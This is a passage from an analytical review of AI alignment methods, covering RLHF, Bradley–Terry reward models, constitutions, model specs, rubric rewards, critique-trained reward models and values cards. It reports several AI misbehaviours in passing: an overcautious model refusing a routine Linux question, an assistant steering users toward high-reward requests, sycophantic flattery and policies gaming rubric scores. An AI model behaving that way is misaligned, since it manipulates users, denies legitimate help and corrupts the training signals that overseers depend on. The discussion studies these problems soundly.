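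Now suppose he asks a chatbot for advice, and annotators who share his view compare three replies, each recommending one of these options. They don't rank leaving against either form of staying, but the interface makes them pick, so they toss a coin for those pairs. They choose staying with the grant over staying without it 95% of the time. If each pair comes up equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit scores staying with the grant 0.66 above leaving, and leaving 0.66 above staying without it. It therefore predicts that people favour the higher-scored option in each of those pairs 66% of the time, rather than the true 50%. A policy that began by recommending all three options equally often, trained on these scores at β = 0.1, would recommend staying with the grant more than 99% of the time.

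An "unsure" button would stop some of this, but it wouldn't show whether the annotator thinks the two replies are equally good or can't compare them. To find out, the developer would have to improve one reply slightly and ask again.

The man may simply not know how much freedom matters to him, and the table fits that reading too. If he thinks every weight in the range is equally likely, staying and leaving both average 5.5 and staying with the grant averages 6.0, so he ought to take the grant. If his preferences really are incomplete, he may choose either. His hesitation looks the same in both cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people do have incomplete preferences, which makes ignorance less likely to be the whole explanation.

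A more practical answer is that annotators compare replies, not the lives the man could lead. An annotator with no view about emigration may still firmly prefer a fourth reply that sets out what he would lose with each choice and asks which loss he could bear. A reward function can rank that reply highest without ranking the two countries. So incommensurable values don't by themselves make RLHF fail, but they do cause problems when every available reply recommends a choice.

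### Must a rational agent maximise expected utility?

Some defenders of utility functions accept that people have gaps in their preferences but say a rational agent wouldn't. Their main argument is the money pump. Suppose the man has accepted the grant and is staying. Somebody offers him the chance to leave, and he takes it, since he prefers neither option. Somebody then offers to let him stay without the grant, and he accepts for the same reason. He has lost the grant through two trades that each seemed reasonable. Gustafsson argued from cases like this in 2022 that rational preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.

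Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with a rule from Thornley and Petersen, never to accept something worse than an option one has already turned down. The man gave up staying with the grant, so he refuses to stay without it, and nobody can money-pump him. But under this rule, two people who face the same choice between leaving and staying may have to treat it differently, because only one of them was ever offered a grant. Gustafsson's argument relies on a principle that rules out this kind of dependence on the past, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think we should reject that principle.

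They also object that exact maximisation is often too hard to compute, even for a powerful system. They add that the theory is little help in predicting what an agent will do or deciding what it ought to want, since even a machine that does nothing maximises some utility function.

These arguments make a good case that maximising expected utility is optional, but they don't show that it is a mistake, and a developer might still choose it because it works. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a reason to avoid it in assistants that operate over long periods. Suppose an assistant receives a reward of 5 for answering a request for a joke and 2 for helping with a tax return. If it maximises total reward over a long conversation, it gains by steering the user away from his taxes and towards asking for jokes. To prevent this, they suggest building assistants that rank outcomes within a given sequence of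 requests but don't rank outcomes from different sequences against each other, although they say it is unclear how to do this at scale. Standard RLHF mostly avoids the problem because it treats each reply as a separate episode.

### Standards that fit a role

People's preferences change over time, vary with context and depend on the people around them, and some are objectionable. Telling an AI system to satisfy someone's preferences is therefore unclear, because it doesn't specify which ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role, which for a self-driving car include the rules of the road.

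For a general chatbot, they propose the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what users want, and it leaves hard choices to them. It puts users' deeper values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and may refuse to help users harm other people.

They also think that RLHF already works somewhat like this, although it is described misleadingly. When a developer asks an annotator which reply follows the instructions better, her answer is evidence about a standard, because she is judging how good each reply is of its kind, as someone might recognise a good saxophone without wanting one.

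This reinterpretation changes what counts as an error, though it could leave every step of the training pipeline unchanged. If annotators reliably choose flattery, a flattering model has matched their preferences, and a preferentist has no direct ground for complaint unless those preferences are uninformed. Someone who aims at the role of a good assistant can say that the annotators were wrong. That is an advantage, but somebody then has to defend the standard for a good assistant without appealing to what annotators chose.

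Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people a system affects to negotiate its standards. This is a form of contractualism, the view that rules get their authority from fair agreement. In one of their examples, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers might measure enjoyment quite well, but it leaves out the claims of copyright holders, who might get a veto under a fair agreement.

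The most obvious objection is that people may not agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow rules people would accept if they negotiated, that groups can often run separate systems when those systems barely affect anyone else, and that agreeing on norms is easier than agreeing on one scale for ranking every outcome. The last reply is plausible. The first is less convincing, because a developer has to guess what people would accept, and her guess could easily resemble her own opinion. Annotators will also disagree about what a standard requires in a given case, so she will still need a voting rule.

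### Asking what is appropriate

The argument about roles concerns how AI should behave, but Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues start from a related claim about how people behave in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). Following the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, they propose that people mostly act as if they were answering three questions: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?

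A woman deciding what to wear to the funeral of a colleague's father can choose dark clothes because that is what colleagues wear to funerals in her culture. She doesn't need to list her outfits and estimate the consequences of each. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the brain makes such decisions by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text.

An account based on reward explains the same woman's choice by assigning a number to each outcome. Wearing a red coat might be worth 1 to her because it is warm, and disapproval −5, so she leaves the coat at home. Both accounts predict dark clothes, but they differ over the source of her motives. In the reward account, the modeller has to supply the numbers, whereas in the theory of appropriateness, her tastes come from her culture and experience.

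The theory is meant to explain five features of norms. Norms depend on context, people follow them mostly without thinking, they sometimes change fast, and people maintain them through approval and disapproval. They are also arbitrary, meaning that a society could have settled on a different rule. People can still care enormously about them. Leibo and colleagues mention a conflict over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three, in which religious dissenters accepted persecution rather than conform.

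*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later version of the theory, doesn't deny the effects of incentives. It claims that pattern completion can explain everything that reward can, and more simply. If both theories fit the same facts, we have to choose between them on simplicity, and it is hard to say which is simpler. The theory of appropriateness needs no reward function, but it assumes something like a large language model in every head. It also risks being too flexible, because almost any action completes some pattern, just as almost any action maximises some utility function. The theory therefore needs to predict which pattern a person will complete.

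Annotators may choose partly by asking what a good annotator would pick, which fits the claim by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that annotators are applying a standard.

The theory also counts against using one standard everywhere. Swearing may be acceptable in a comedy-writing app but not in an app for a kindergarten. Leibo and colleagues complain that too many chatbots talk like a corporate customer-service representative in every setting, and they would prefer many specialised systems that communities can adapt. A reward model could partly account for these differences, because a developer can describe the setting in the prompt. Language models have probably learned many of the norms already. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that they predicted such norms better than nearly all individual people did. But a model can predict a norm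 without following it, and it still needs information about the setting it is in.

Appropriateness is a poor target on its own, as Leibo and colleagues recognise. Slave-owning societies considered slavery appropriate. In a milder example from Leibo and colleagues, women volunteer for thankless tasks at work, and are asked to do them, more often than men. A system that learned only what is customary would learn these patterns along with the rules of politeness. Requiring standards that people can justify to one another is meant to exclude such patterns, so the two proposals differ more than their shared emphasis on norms suggests.

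### What 94 papers mean by "values"

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature to examine how far alignment researchers treat preferences as values. They started with four influential papers on training models from preferences, including the 2017 paper on Atari games and the InstructGPT paper, and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by citations, dropped those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

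The table gives the main findings, along with how often two readers gave the same answer to the question behind each one.

| Finding | Share of papers | Readers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't define or describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses preferences to stand for values | 82% | 86% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Doesn't say whose values | 91% | 80% |
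| Describes values thinly, with no social context | 66% | 53% |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51% |

The findings about preferences and measurement look fairly reliable, but the last two don't, because the readers agreed on them only about half the time. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the figures they publish for the individual questions average 70%. Their numbers on annotators are also hard to reconcile. They say that 29 papers reported how many people had judged outputs, and that 77% of the papers using human judges did not. If those 29 papers were the other 23%, about 126 papers would have used human judges, but there were only 94 papers in total.

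The sampling matters more than these details. Every paper in the review cites work on learning from preferences, so unsurprisingly most use preferences. The review describes the research tradition around RLHF and can't show how common preferentism is in alignment research as a whole.

Even within that tradition, the missing definitions are striking. A paper about a faster training algorithm may not need a theory of value if it claims only to fit labels better. Some papers deliberately set the question aside, as the InstructGPT paper does by claiming only to match the preferences of a specific group. The problem arises when later papers or company announcements drop that qualification.

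Smart and colleagues go further, arguing that anyone who adopts preference optimisation is committed to believing that values are individual, static and reducible to a single value. That doesn't follow, because a developer can fit one score for convenience while believing that it mixes several values and will soon be out of date. Smart and colleagues more usefully suggest that researchers examine what the datasets contain. They say that many datasets consist largely of nonsensical conversations in which the annotator picks the less absurd of two unrealistic replies.

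### Helpful, honest and harmless

When these papers name values, they often use the three that Anthropic's researchers proposed in 2021: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) examine each in turn. They accept that RLHF has improved language models in various ways, but deny that it is enough to make them safe or ethical. One of their objections is that Anthropic avoided the ethical question by letting annotators decide what these words meant.

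One objection to using RLHF to make models harmless is that if both replies are harmful, training still rewards the less harmful one. A developer could fix this by letting annotators reject both.

Honesty is harder to fix. Anthropic's definition of it includes calibration, so a model should be right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that a language model can't inspect its own certainty, so "I'm not sure" reflects how people write about a subject rather than how likely the model is to be wrong. That claim is open to dispute, but comparisons have a problem with calibration whether or not it is true. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on some kind of question and writes two versions of each answer, one with "certainly" and the other with "I'm about 80% sure". Annotators check the facts, then pick the confident version when the answer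 is right and the hedged one when it is wrong. The hedged version is the honest one, but the confident version wins 80% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores it 1.4 higher.

A different reward would favor the hedged version. If each answer is penalized by the square of the difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the confident version loses 0.20 on average and the hedged one 0.16. A single-number reward can therefore encourage calibration, but training on these annotators' choices discourages it. Each annotator sees only one answer and so can't judge calibration, which is a property of many answers together.

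A model's helpfulness can depend on who is using it. It may serve English speakers well and others badly, and comparing two English replies can't reveal this difference. Helpfulness also conflicts with harmlessness. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues give the example of an overcautious model that avoids answering "How do I kill a Linux process", a routine question about stopping a program.

More broadly, they take a sociotechnical view, in which an AI system includes its users, its developers and the institutions around it. Some harms arise only at that level. For example, ten thousand flattering product reviews can ruin a marketplace, but an annotator who sees only one has no reason to mark it down, because it is harmless on its own. They borrow the phrase "the curse of flexibility" from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argued that software can do so many things that nobody knows what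 it should do or should never do. A general chatbot is an extreme case. Better comparisons won't solve these problems, because the replies don't contain the necessary information. The problems call for monitoring and rules about use, which RLHF was never designed to replace.

Leaving the words undefined also has an advantage. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that helpfulness is hard to specify formally, but a model can learn it approximately from people's ratings. Any definition short enough to write down would probably miss cases that people recognise at once. The vagueness is a bigger problem for honesty than for helpfulness, because annotators' immediate reactions can be systematically wrong about what is honest, while their reactions are at least a large part of what "helpful" means.

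### What a reward can express and what comparisons teach

Defenders of reward functions have a strong reply to most of these criticisms. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a utility function can represent any preferences that meet the theorem's conditions, including unselfish ones and those that respect norms. A reward function can subtract 10 for breaking a promise or add 10 for protecting a stranger. Among a limited set of responses, it can even represent an absolute rule, if the penalty for breaking the rule exceeds anything that other qualities could add.

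A single number still can't represent a preferential gap, and a reward can depend only on what is in its input. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a reward for keeping promises needs a record of what was promised. For a chatbot, the input usually includes promises from earlier in the same conversation but may not include one made last month.

The reply's generality is also a weakness. Even if some reward function would capture a norm, the developer has to find that function using comparisons, and the comparisons may not lead her to it.

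A model trained with RLHF can learn to ask for clarification when it is unsure. Suppose annotators prefer a clarifying question to a guess 70% of the time when a request is ambiguous, but only 10% of the time when it is clear. A reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of request will score the question 0.8 above the guess for ambiguous requests and 2.2 below it for clear ones, which is what the developer wants. If the reward model can't distinguish them, and only one request in ten is ambiguous, annotators prefer the question in 16% of comparisons overall and it scores 1.7 below the guess, so training discourages the model from asking even when a request is ambiguous.

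Telling annotators to apply a norm helps in the same conditional way. Suppose the guidelines say that an assistant should keep a third person's secrets unless someone is in danger, and every annotator follows them perfectly. A reward function can easily express this rule and its exception. But if danger comes up in one comparison out of a thousand, a dataset with as many prompts as InstructGPT's 33,000 would contain about 33 examples. A reward model that scores the wrong response 3 points higher in those cases has an average loss only 0.003 higher than one that scores the right response 3 points higher. The developer would hardly notice the difference, but it could matter to someone in danger. The developer could collect thousands more comparisons about emergencies, even though the exception can be written in one sentence.

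## Training on stated standards and reasons

A developer who can write an exception for emergencies in one sentence doesn't need annotators' choices to reveal it. She can give the sentence to an AI judge and have it compare replies in thousands of invented emergencies. She can also list what a good reply to a particular request should contain, or ask annotators to write down their reasons. These methods all use more information than a choice between replies, though most still give the policy a single score for each reply.

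### One request, judged four ways

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a comforting message to a friend who has lost his job. One reply acknowledges how hard this must be and suggests meeting for coffee. Another tells the friend that everything happens for a reason and that he shouldn't stress too much. The human critique of the second reply is that it minimises the friend's pain and lacks real empathy.

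If an annotator picks a sympathetic reply over another without giving a reason, the developer learns which reply the annotator preferred but not why. The annotator may have chosen it for its sympathy, its more careful wording or something else.

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with weights. The developer might write this one and have an AI judge check both replies against it:

| Criterion | Weight | Sympathetic reply | Breezy reply |
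|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges that losing the job hurts | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Doesn't dismiss his feelings | 3 | Yes | No |
| Offers something specific | 2 | Yes | No |
| Sounds like a friend | 2 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 0.8 | 0.5 |

She can now see what the breezy reply lacks. She also sets the importance of each criterion herself, whereas the Bradley–Terry model infers it from how often people choose one reply over another. But if the policy receives only the total score, some of this information is lost again. A warm message with no specific offer would also score 0.8, so training would reward it as much as the sympathetic reply, although the two have different faults.

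A written principle applies to many requests, and anyone can read and dispute it. But the AI judge has to decide what the principle means, and its choice between two replies still yields a single bit of information. If the principle asks for "the more supportive reply" to a distressed friend, the judge might pick the sympathetic one because it takes his distress seriously, or the breezy one because it could cheer him up.

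A written critique records what one annotator noticed about a pair of responses, including faults nobody thought to put in a rubric. It doesn't show how much those faults should matter in other cases, such as a message to someone who is glad to be out of a job they hated.

### Constitutions and specifications

Anthropic introduced training on written principles in 2022 under the name Constitutional AI. As Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, the developer writes a fairly short list of principles, a language model uses them to compare replies, and the policy learns from the comparisons. The list replaces thousands of human labels. When developers fit a reward model to the AI's comparisons, each reply again receives a single score.

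A short list of principles leaves unclear how a model should respond in many situations. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of an exhausted parent whose son refuses to take his Ritalin. They asked Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, to choose the most relevant principle from its constitution at each turn. It chose one about not giving medical advice, then one about encouraging "life, liberty, and personal security". It is hard to tell from either how the model should respond to the parent. A 2023 project that drew principles from the public produced similarly vague statements, such as "The AI should be fun".

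Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023. Claude had difficulty applying those guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026). The replacement, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is much longer, at over 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by the count in Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026). It also gives reasons, because Anthropic thinks explaining its intentions makes training more likely to cultivate good values, but Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to them.

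The Bloomberg journalist Georgi Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses its constitution both to rank responses and to create synthetic training data. Ranking reduces the text to an order of better and worse responses. If the synthetic data consist of example replies, the policy can learn from their full wording by imitating them, without a reward, although the examples still have to be selected for quality.

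OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes hard rules that neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override, and defaults that they can. For example, a user's request to be roasted generally overrides the default against abuse. The Spec also includes lists of considerations for grey areas and pairs of good and bad replies. In one pair, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The good reply supplies the plan, and the bad one first makes him think about the ethics.

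OpenAI says the Model Spec describes the behaviour the company wants, not how it produces it, and that different behaviours often need different training techniques. A reader can therefore check a reply against the Model Spec but can't tell how a given sentence became a training signal, or whether that process used a single numerical score.

A written standard does not guarantee the behaviour it describes. The Model Spec already had a section against sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update.

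### Rubrics as rewards

Rubrics are narrower than constitutions, since developers can write one for each prompt. If criterion *j* has weight *w_j*, and *c_j* is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 otherwise, a simple rubric reward is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a special case of training on a rubric, where the only criterion is whether the answer is correct. Rubrics extend the same training to requests with no single correct answer, such as the message to the friend.

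The criteria can come from experts or software. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called QuRL that writes criteria for each question using web material. Rubrics can also help where a correct answer exists. The survey cites one project that penalises unsound steps in mathematical solutions that still reach the right result. In another project it cites, combining rubrics for open questions with automatic checks for closed ones worked better than either alone.

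*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) presents interpretability as the main advantage of rubric rewards, because explicit criteria show what makes up the score. This is an improvement over a reward model whose reasons nobody can read, but the policy can still exploit the score. A policy trained on the rubric above could learn to end every message with an offer of coffee, even messages to friends on another continent. A weighted average also lets good qualities make up for bad ones. If a fault should never be acceptable, the developer can set the whole score to zero when the judge finds it.

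### Learning from written critiques

Wang and colleagues work with reward models that write a critique of two replies before picking one. Developers usually train these models by rewarding the correct pick. With only two options, a model can often make the correct pick for bad reasons.

In one example, a human and a model compare two replies explaining the causes of the French Revolution, and both prefer the same one. The human preferred it because the other reply was inaccurate, but the model's stated reason is that both are factually correct and this one is better structured. A comparison records only which reply each preferred, so it would show perfect agreement despite their different reasons.

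Wang and colleagues measured how often a model picks the correct reply but gives a critique that doesn't match the human's. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to compare the critiques. The mismatch occurred in 26% of correct picks for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller specialised model. These rates probably overstate how many critiques are bad, since two people can prefer the same reply for different good reasons.

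Their method gives the reward model a bonus for matching the human's main points:

$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format}\\ 0 & \text{if it picks the wrong reply}\\ 1 & \text{if it picks the right reply for other reasons}\\ 1+\lambda & \text{if it picks the right reply for matching reasons}\end{cases}$$

Here λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. The model's critique matches the human's if they share enough points, after deductions for points the model misses and points it adds. Without the deduction for added points, a model could presumably earn the bonus by listing as many faults as it could.

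Few datasets contain human critiques, so the researchers trained another network to predict the bonus for those of their 164,000 comparisons that had no human critique. They kept updating that network as the reward model's critiques changed. Giving the bonus only where a human critique existed worked worse than ignoring the critiques.

The table shows how often several kinds of reward model picked the better reply, averaged over seven tests.

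| Reward model | Size (parameters) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Writes critiques, trained on picks only | 7 billion | 61.6% |
| Writes critiques, trained on picks and human critiques | 7 billion | 63.4% |
| Best small model that outputs a single score | 8 billion | 68.7% |
| Best critique-writing model trained on picks only | 32 billion | 70.4% |
| Large model that outputs a single score | 70 billion | 71.8% |
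| Writes critiques, trained on picks and human critiques | 32 billion | 73.0% |

Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8% for their smaller model, but its seven published scores average 63.4%. Human critiques therefore added about 1.9 points at that size, rather than the 3.2 implied by the reported average. The small single-score model, which is closer to ordinary RLHF, scored considerably higher. Training on written reasons gave better results than single scores only in the larger model, and the comparison is imperfect because the single-score models started from different language models.

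The researchers then trained two policies, one with each kind of 7-billion-parameter critique writer. Across four AI judges, the policy whose reward model had learned from human critiques won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, with the rest tied. Its lead was 23 points with one judge and under 6 with another. This is decent evidence that training on reasons works better than training on labels alone. The test didn't include a comparison with a Bradley–Terry reward model, and no person judged the replies.

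To train these policies, the researchers had the replies compete in a knockout tournament and converted the results into one score per reply, so the critiques themselves never reached the policy. In a separate test, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the replies using the critiques. Critiques from the model that had learned from people led to slightly better rewrites, with success on a set of coding problems rising from 82.3% to 87.2%. This test used the text of the critiques directly, but it improved only those replies and not the policy.

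### What people attend to when they choose well

Critiques explain a choice between existing replies. Klingefjord and colleagues start earlier, by asking what someone should pay attention to when deciding how to reply. They define a value as a set of such considerations that matter to a person for their own sake. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a proper talk, but only the second consideration reflects a value.

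They recruited 500 people, representative of the US by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose 10-year-old won't do his homework, and one about what weapons the rioters carried at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what ChatGPT should consider. If a participant answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked about a time when they had acted on the idea, or about someone they admired for living by it and what that person would have paid attention to. It summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit. Participants who began with "Abortion is murder" could still end up with a card, and 97% of all participants did.

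Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a fictional person moved from one card's value to another's. Participants read three stories each and said whether the person had become wiser. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows, each tied to a context such as advising someone in distress. The median participant took 15 minutes.

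The researchers rank the values in each context with PageRank, a method designed for ranking web pages by their links. Suppose participants judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. A simple count gives A and D one vote each. PageRank passes part of A's score on to D, so with the usual settings D gets 47% of the total, A 34% and B 18%. The result is again a numerical ranking, but of values within a context rather than of replies. The method also relies on judgements of wisdom forming a chain, much as the Bradley–Terry model does with preferences. The graph contained one small cycle, which the researchers left out of the ranking.

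PageRank may give more weight to less common experience. On the abortion question, women who had considered an abortion expressed the value "Informed Autonomy" most often. As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. This is one value on one question, so it is only weak evidence that the method finds expertise.

About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their value's place in the graph was fair. Ratings were also higher than for two online exercises in which similar samples of people submitted and voted on written statements.

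People could approve a card even if it didn't capture a value they already held. GPT-4 led the interviews and drafted the cards, and most people in Wu's experiment accepted a choice they had never made. GPT-4 also wrote each story to make the change look like progress. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. A good test would be to show people equally persuasive stories for the reverse change.

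Participants asked to select values that would be wise for their question chose 38.2% of the cards written for it and 38.3% of those written for the other questions. The researchers conclude that the values carry over to new situations. But the cards may also be broad enough to suit most situations, which would undermine the claim that they give specific guidance. Software had also picked out cards similar to each participant's own, so the test partly measured similarity.

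The 2024 paper leaves training to future work. It suggests finding the top value for a context and having annotators or an AI rate how well each reply follows it. The result would still be a score, but it would measure something narrower than "better", and anyone could look up the card it was based on.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* partly did this in 2024. The developers had a language model identify what deserved attention in each user's situation and write replies based on it, then trained a small model on those replies with ordinary fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. The small model marks which consideration inspired each part of its reply. The marks help readers, but the model generates them like any other text, so they don't prove that the consideration shaped the reply. The considerations also came from synthetic data, not from the 500 Americans.

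### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) place this work in a larger programme to have AI systems and institutions use "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value or norm without dictating which ones people should hold. They compare these models to a grammar, which constrains how sentences are formed but not what people say with them.

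A model could be thick in several ways. It could require a fixed format, as values cards do. It could accept a norm only if some community practises it, or a value only if it holds up from many points of view. Or it could record why one value improves on another, for example because the better value shows when honesty should come before tact.

They argue that plain text lacks this structure. Suppose a system is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts. Nothing in the word "helpful" connects it to learning or integrity, so the system may treat similar requests differently.

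This is a fair criticism of a one-line principle. It applies less to the Model Spec, which ranks its instructions and illustrates hard cases, although Edelman and colleagues list that document as an example of values as text. A values card is also text that a language model has to interpret. Its format controls what goes into the system, but developers would still have to test the outputs.

The format also isn't neutral. Some participants began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and ended with considerations such as finding mentors with more life experience. Many may have welcomed the change, but for someone who thinks that obeying scripture is what matters, the card leaves out the central point.

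Most of the programme is still a proposal, as Edelman and colleagues say. Researchers have built the elicitation process, and there are early formal models of how an agent could learn a group's norms or work out which rules people would agree to. Three other parts are still ideas: assistants that protect a user's lasting values, AI representatives that negotiate for citizens, and intermediaries that pay companies according to how much they improve customers' lives.

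Training on explicit values can also make models less safe. *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (2025) found that models fine-tuned to express particular values were more prone to harmful behaviour than models without fine-tuning, and slightly riskier on standard safety tests than models fine-tuned for other purposes. The researchers attribute this to the models writing in line with their values, which can make the harm worse. The safety of training on a clear standard therefore depends on the values it contains.

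### Authors, judges and new cases

Written standards make it easier to see who decides how a model should behave. Dozens of OpenAI employees have contributed text to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the changes. *Claude's Constitution* names five people as authors, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Publication lets outsiders dispute the wording, and companies invite their comments, but the companies make the final decisions. In ordinary RLHF, too, a few employees write the guidelines that annotators follow.

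The judge's interpretation is harder to inspect. Wang and colleagues asked AI models whether 49 critiques were sound. Without a human critique for reference, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time, GPT-5 mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%, which is worse than chance. When given the human's main points, they were right 92%, 86% and 73% of the time. The sample is tiny and the models are no longer the latest, but the results suggest that developers should check an AI judge's reasons against people's, as well as its choices.

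Stated standards also don't cover every case. OpenAI argues that more intelligent models will still need them, because intelligence doesn't settle which trade-offs to make between values. It compares the Model Spec to a constitution that needs case law, and admits that training can't cover every situation and that a model may learn the right output for the wrong reason. Anthropic gives Claude reasons to help it where no rule applies. That seems sensible, and a direct test would be to train two models on the same rules, one with the reasons and one without, and compare them on cases the rules don't mention.

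Companies revise their stated standards. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a new version of the Model Spec on 18 August, which clarifies how the assistant should handle false premises and removes guidance written for older models. Making such a revision is much easier than collecting a new set of comparisons, but somebody first has to notice the problem, and some standards become clear only in use. For example, the rubric for the friend's message rewards a specific offer of help. If the friend has asked everyone to leave him alone for a week, the judge will keep giving points for the offer of coffee until a person sees that the criterion no longer fits.

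## Goals that take shape through activity

A developer can correct a rubric once somebody knows what a good reply would have been, but often nobody knows that until they have done some of the work. A scientist may find her real question halfway through an experiment, and people who marry at 25 can't say in much detail what they will want from the marriage at 50. If many goals develop this way, what someone prefers at the start is a poor guide to what they are trying to achieve.

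Suppose a writer begins an essay about her father's hardware shop, which has just closed, and writes five drafts over a month.

| Draft | Contents | Her aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fond stories about the shop | To pay tribute to her father |
| 2 | The same stories, better told, with a mention of the notebook where he wrote down customers' debts | The same tribute, with less sentiment |
| 3 | An uneven draft about the notebook | To understand why he hardly ever collected the money |
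| 4 | An angry account of what the family went without | To hold him responsible |
| 5 | The notebook as the customers saw it and as the family saw it | To show what one person's generosity can cost those closest to him |

On the first day she would have called the essay a tribute, and she would have been right. She mentioned the notebook only for colour, but while writing about it she began to wonder about the money. Preferences that people construct during a survey also form late, but they can shift with the wording of a question. Her aim, by contrast, changed because she learned something about her subject, and she can explain what the tribute left out.

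### Finding an aim by acting

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that aims generally take shape through activity. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) he called them "ends-in-view", meaning results that a person foresees and uses to direct what she is doing now. She revises them as she finds out what pursuing them involves. Dewey compared aims to the targets that people set up, when they were already shooting, to make shooting more effective and more interesting.

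In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey retold Charles Lamb's comic story about the origin of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners discover that the meat is delicious, and they then build houses and burn them down to get more. Dewey argued that this behavior would not be absurd if the value of an end did not depend on the means of achieving it.

In the pork story, people overlook the loss of their houses, which an ordinary theory of preference can explain. The owners want both pork and houses, and an oven would give them both. The writer's case is different because her goal changes. She ends up wanting a different essay, while the pork eaters want the same dinner and need only a less destructive way to cook it.

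Talbot Brewer's *The Retrieval of Ethics* (2009) is about changes of this deeper kind. He describes a blues singer searching for the best way to sing one phrase, with no finished version in her head to match. She tries the phrase, hears something in it that she hadn't noticed, and tries again with a better sense of what she is listening for. Brewer calls such activities dialectical. No one fully understands their value at the outset, but people come to understand it better by taking part, and that understanding helps them take part better. His other examples include friendship, conversation, philosophy and parenthood.

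Brewer argues against what he calls the "world-making" conception of action, in which every action gets its point from the state of affairs it's meant to bring about. On that view, the singer wants a certain sound to exist, so a machine that produced the same sound would serve her just as well. Brewer thinks she was instead trying to hear what was good in the phrase, and that the sound came out of that search.

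Being absorbed in an activity isn't enough to make it dialectical. A person can be happily absorbed in inventing clever but bad arguments, and Brewer would say that he hasn't grasped what is good about philosophy. Other people who know an activity well can often see when someone is missing the point. This makes it possible to say that the writer's aim improved over the month as well as changed.

In a review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Tamar Schapiro points out that someone who loves philosophy will want to write a particular paper, and fulfils that desire by writing it. She argues that Brewer is so keen to keep production out of his account that it becomes hard to see how desires could set ends at all, or how anyone could fulfil them. This seems right. The writer had a definite aim on each day of the month, and a comparison she made on the second day would have recorded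 that day's aim correctly. But the objection to RLHF depends only on a more modest claim than Brewer's whole theory of desire, which is that working towards one end can change which end a person sets next.

Brewer builds on the work of Alasdair MacIntyre, who put more emphasis on other people. In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre defined a practice as a complex, cooperative and socially established activity with its own standards of excellence. Trying to meet those standards gives people goods that they can't get any other way. It also extends their abilities and their ideas of what the activity is for. Football and farming are practices in this sense, but throwing a ball well or planting turnips isn't.

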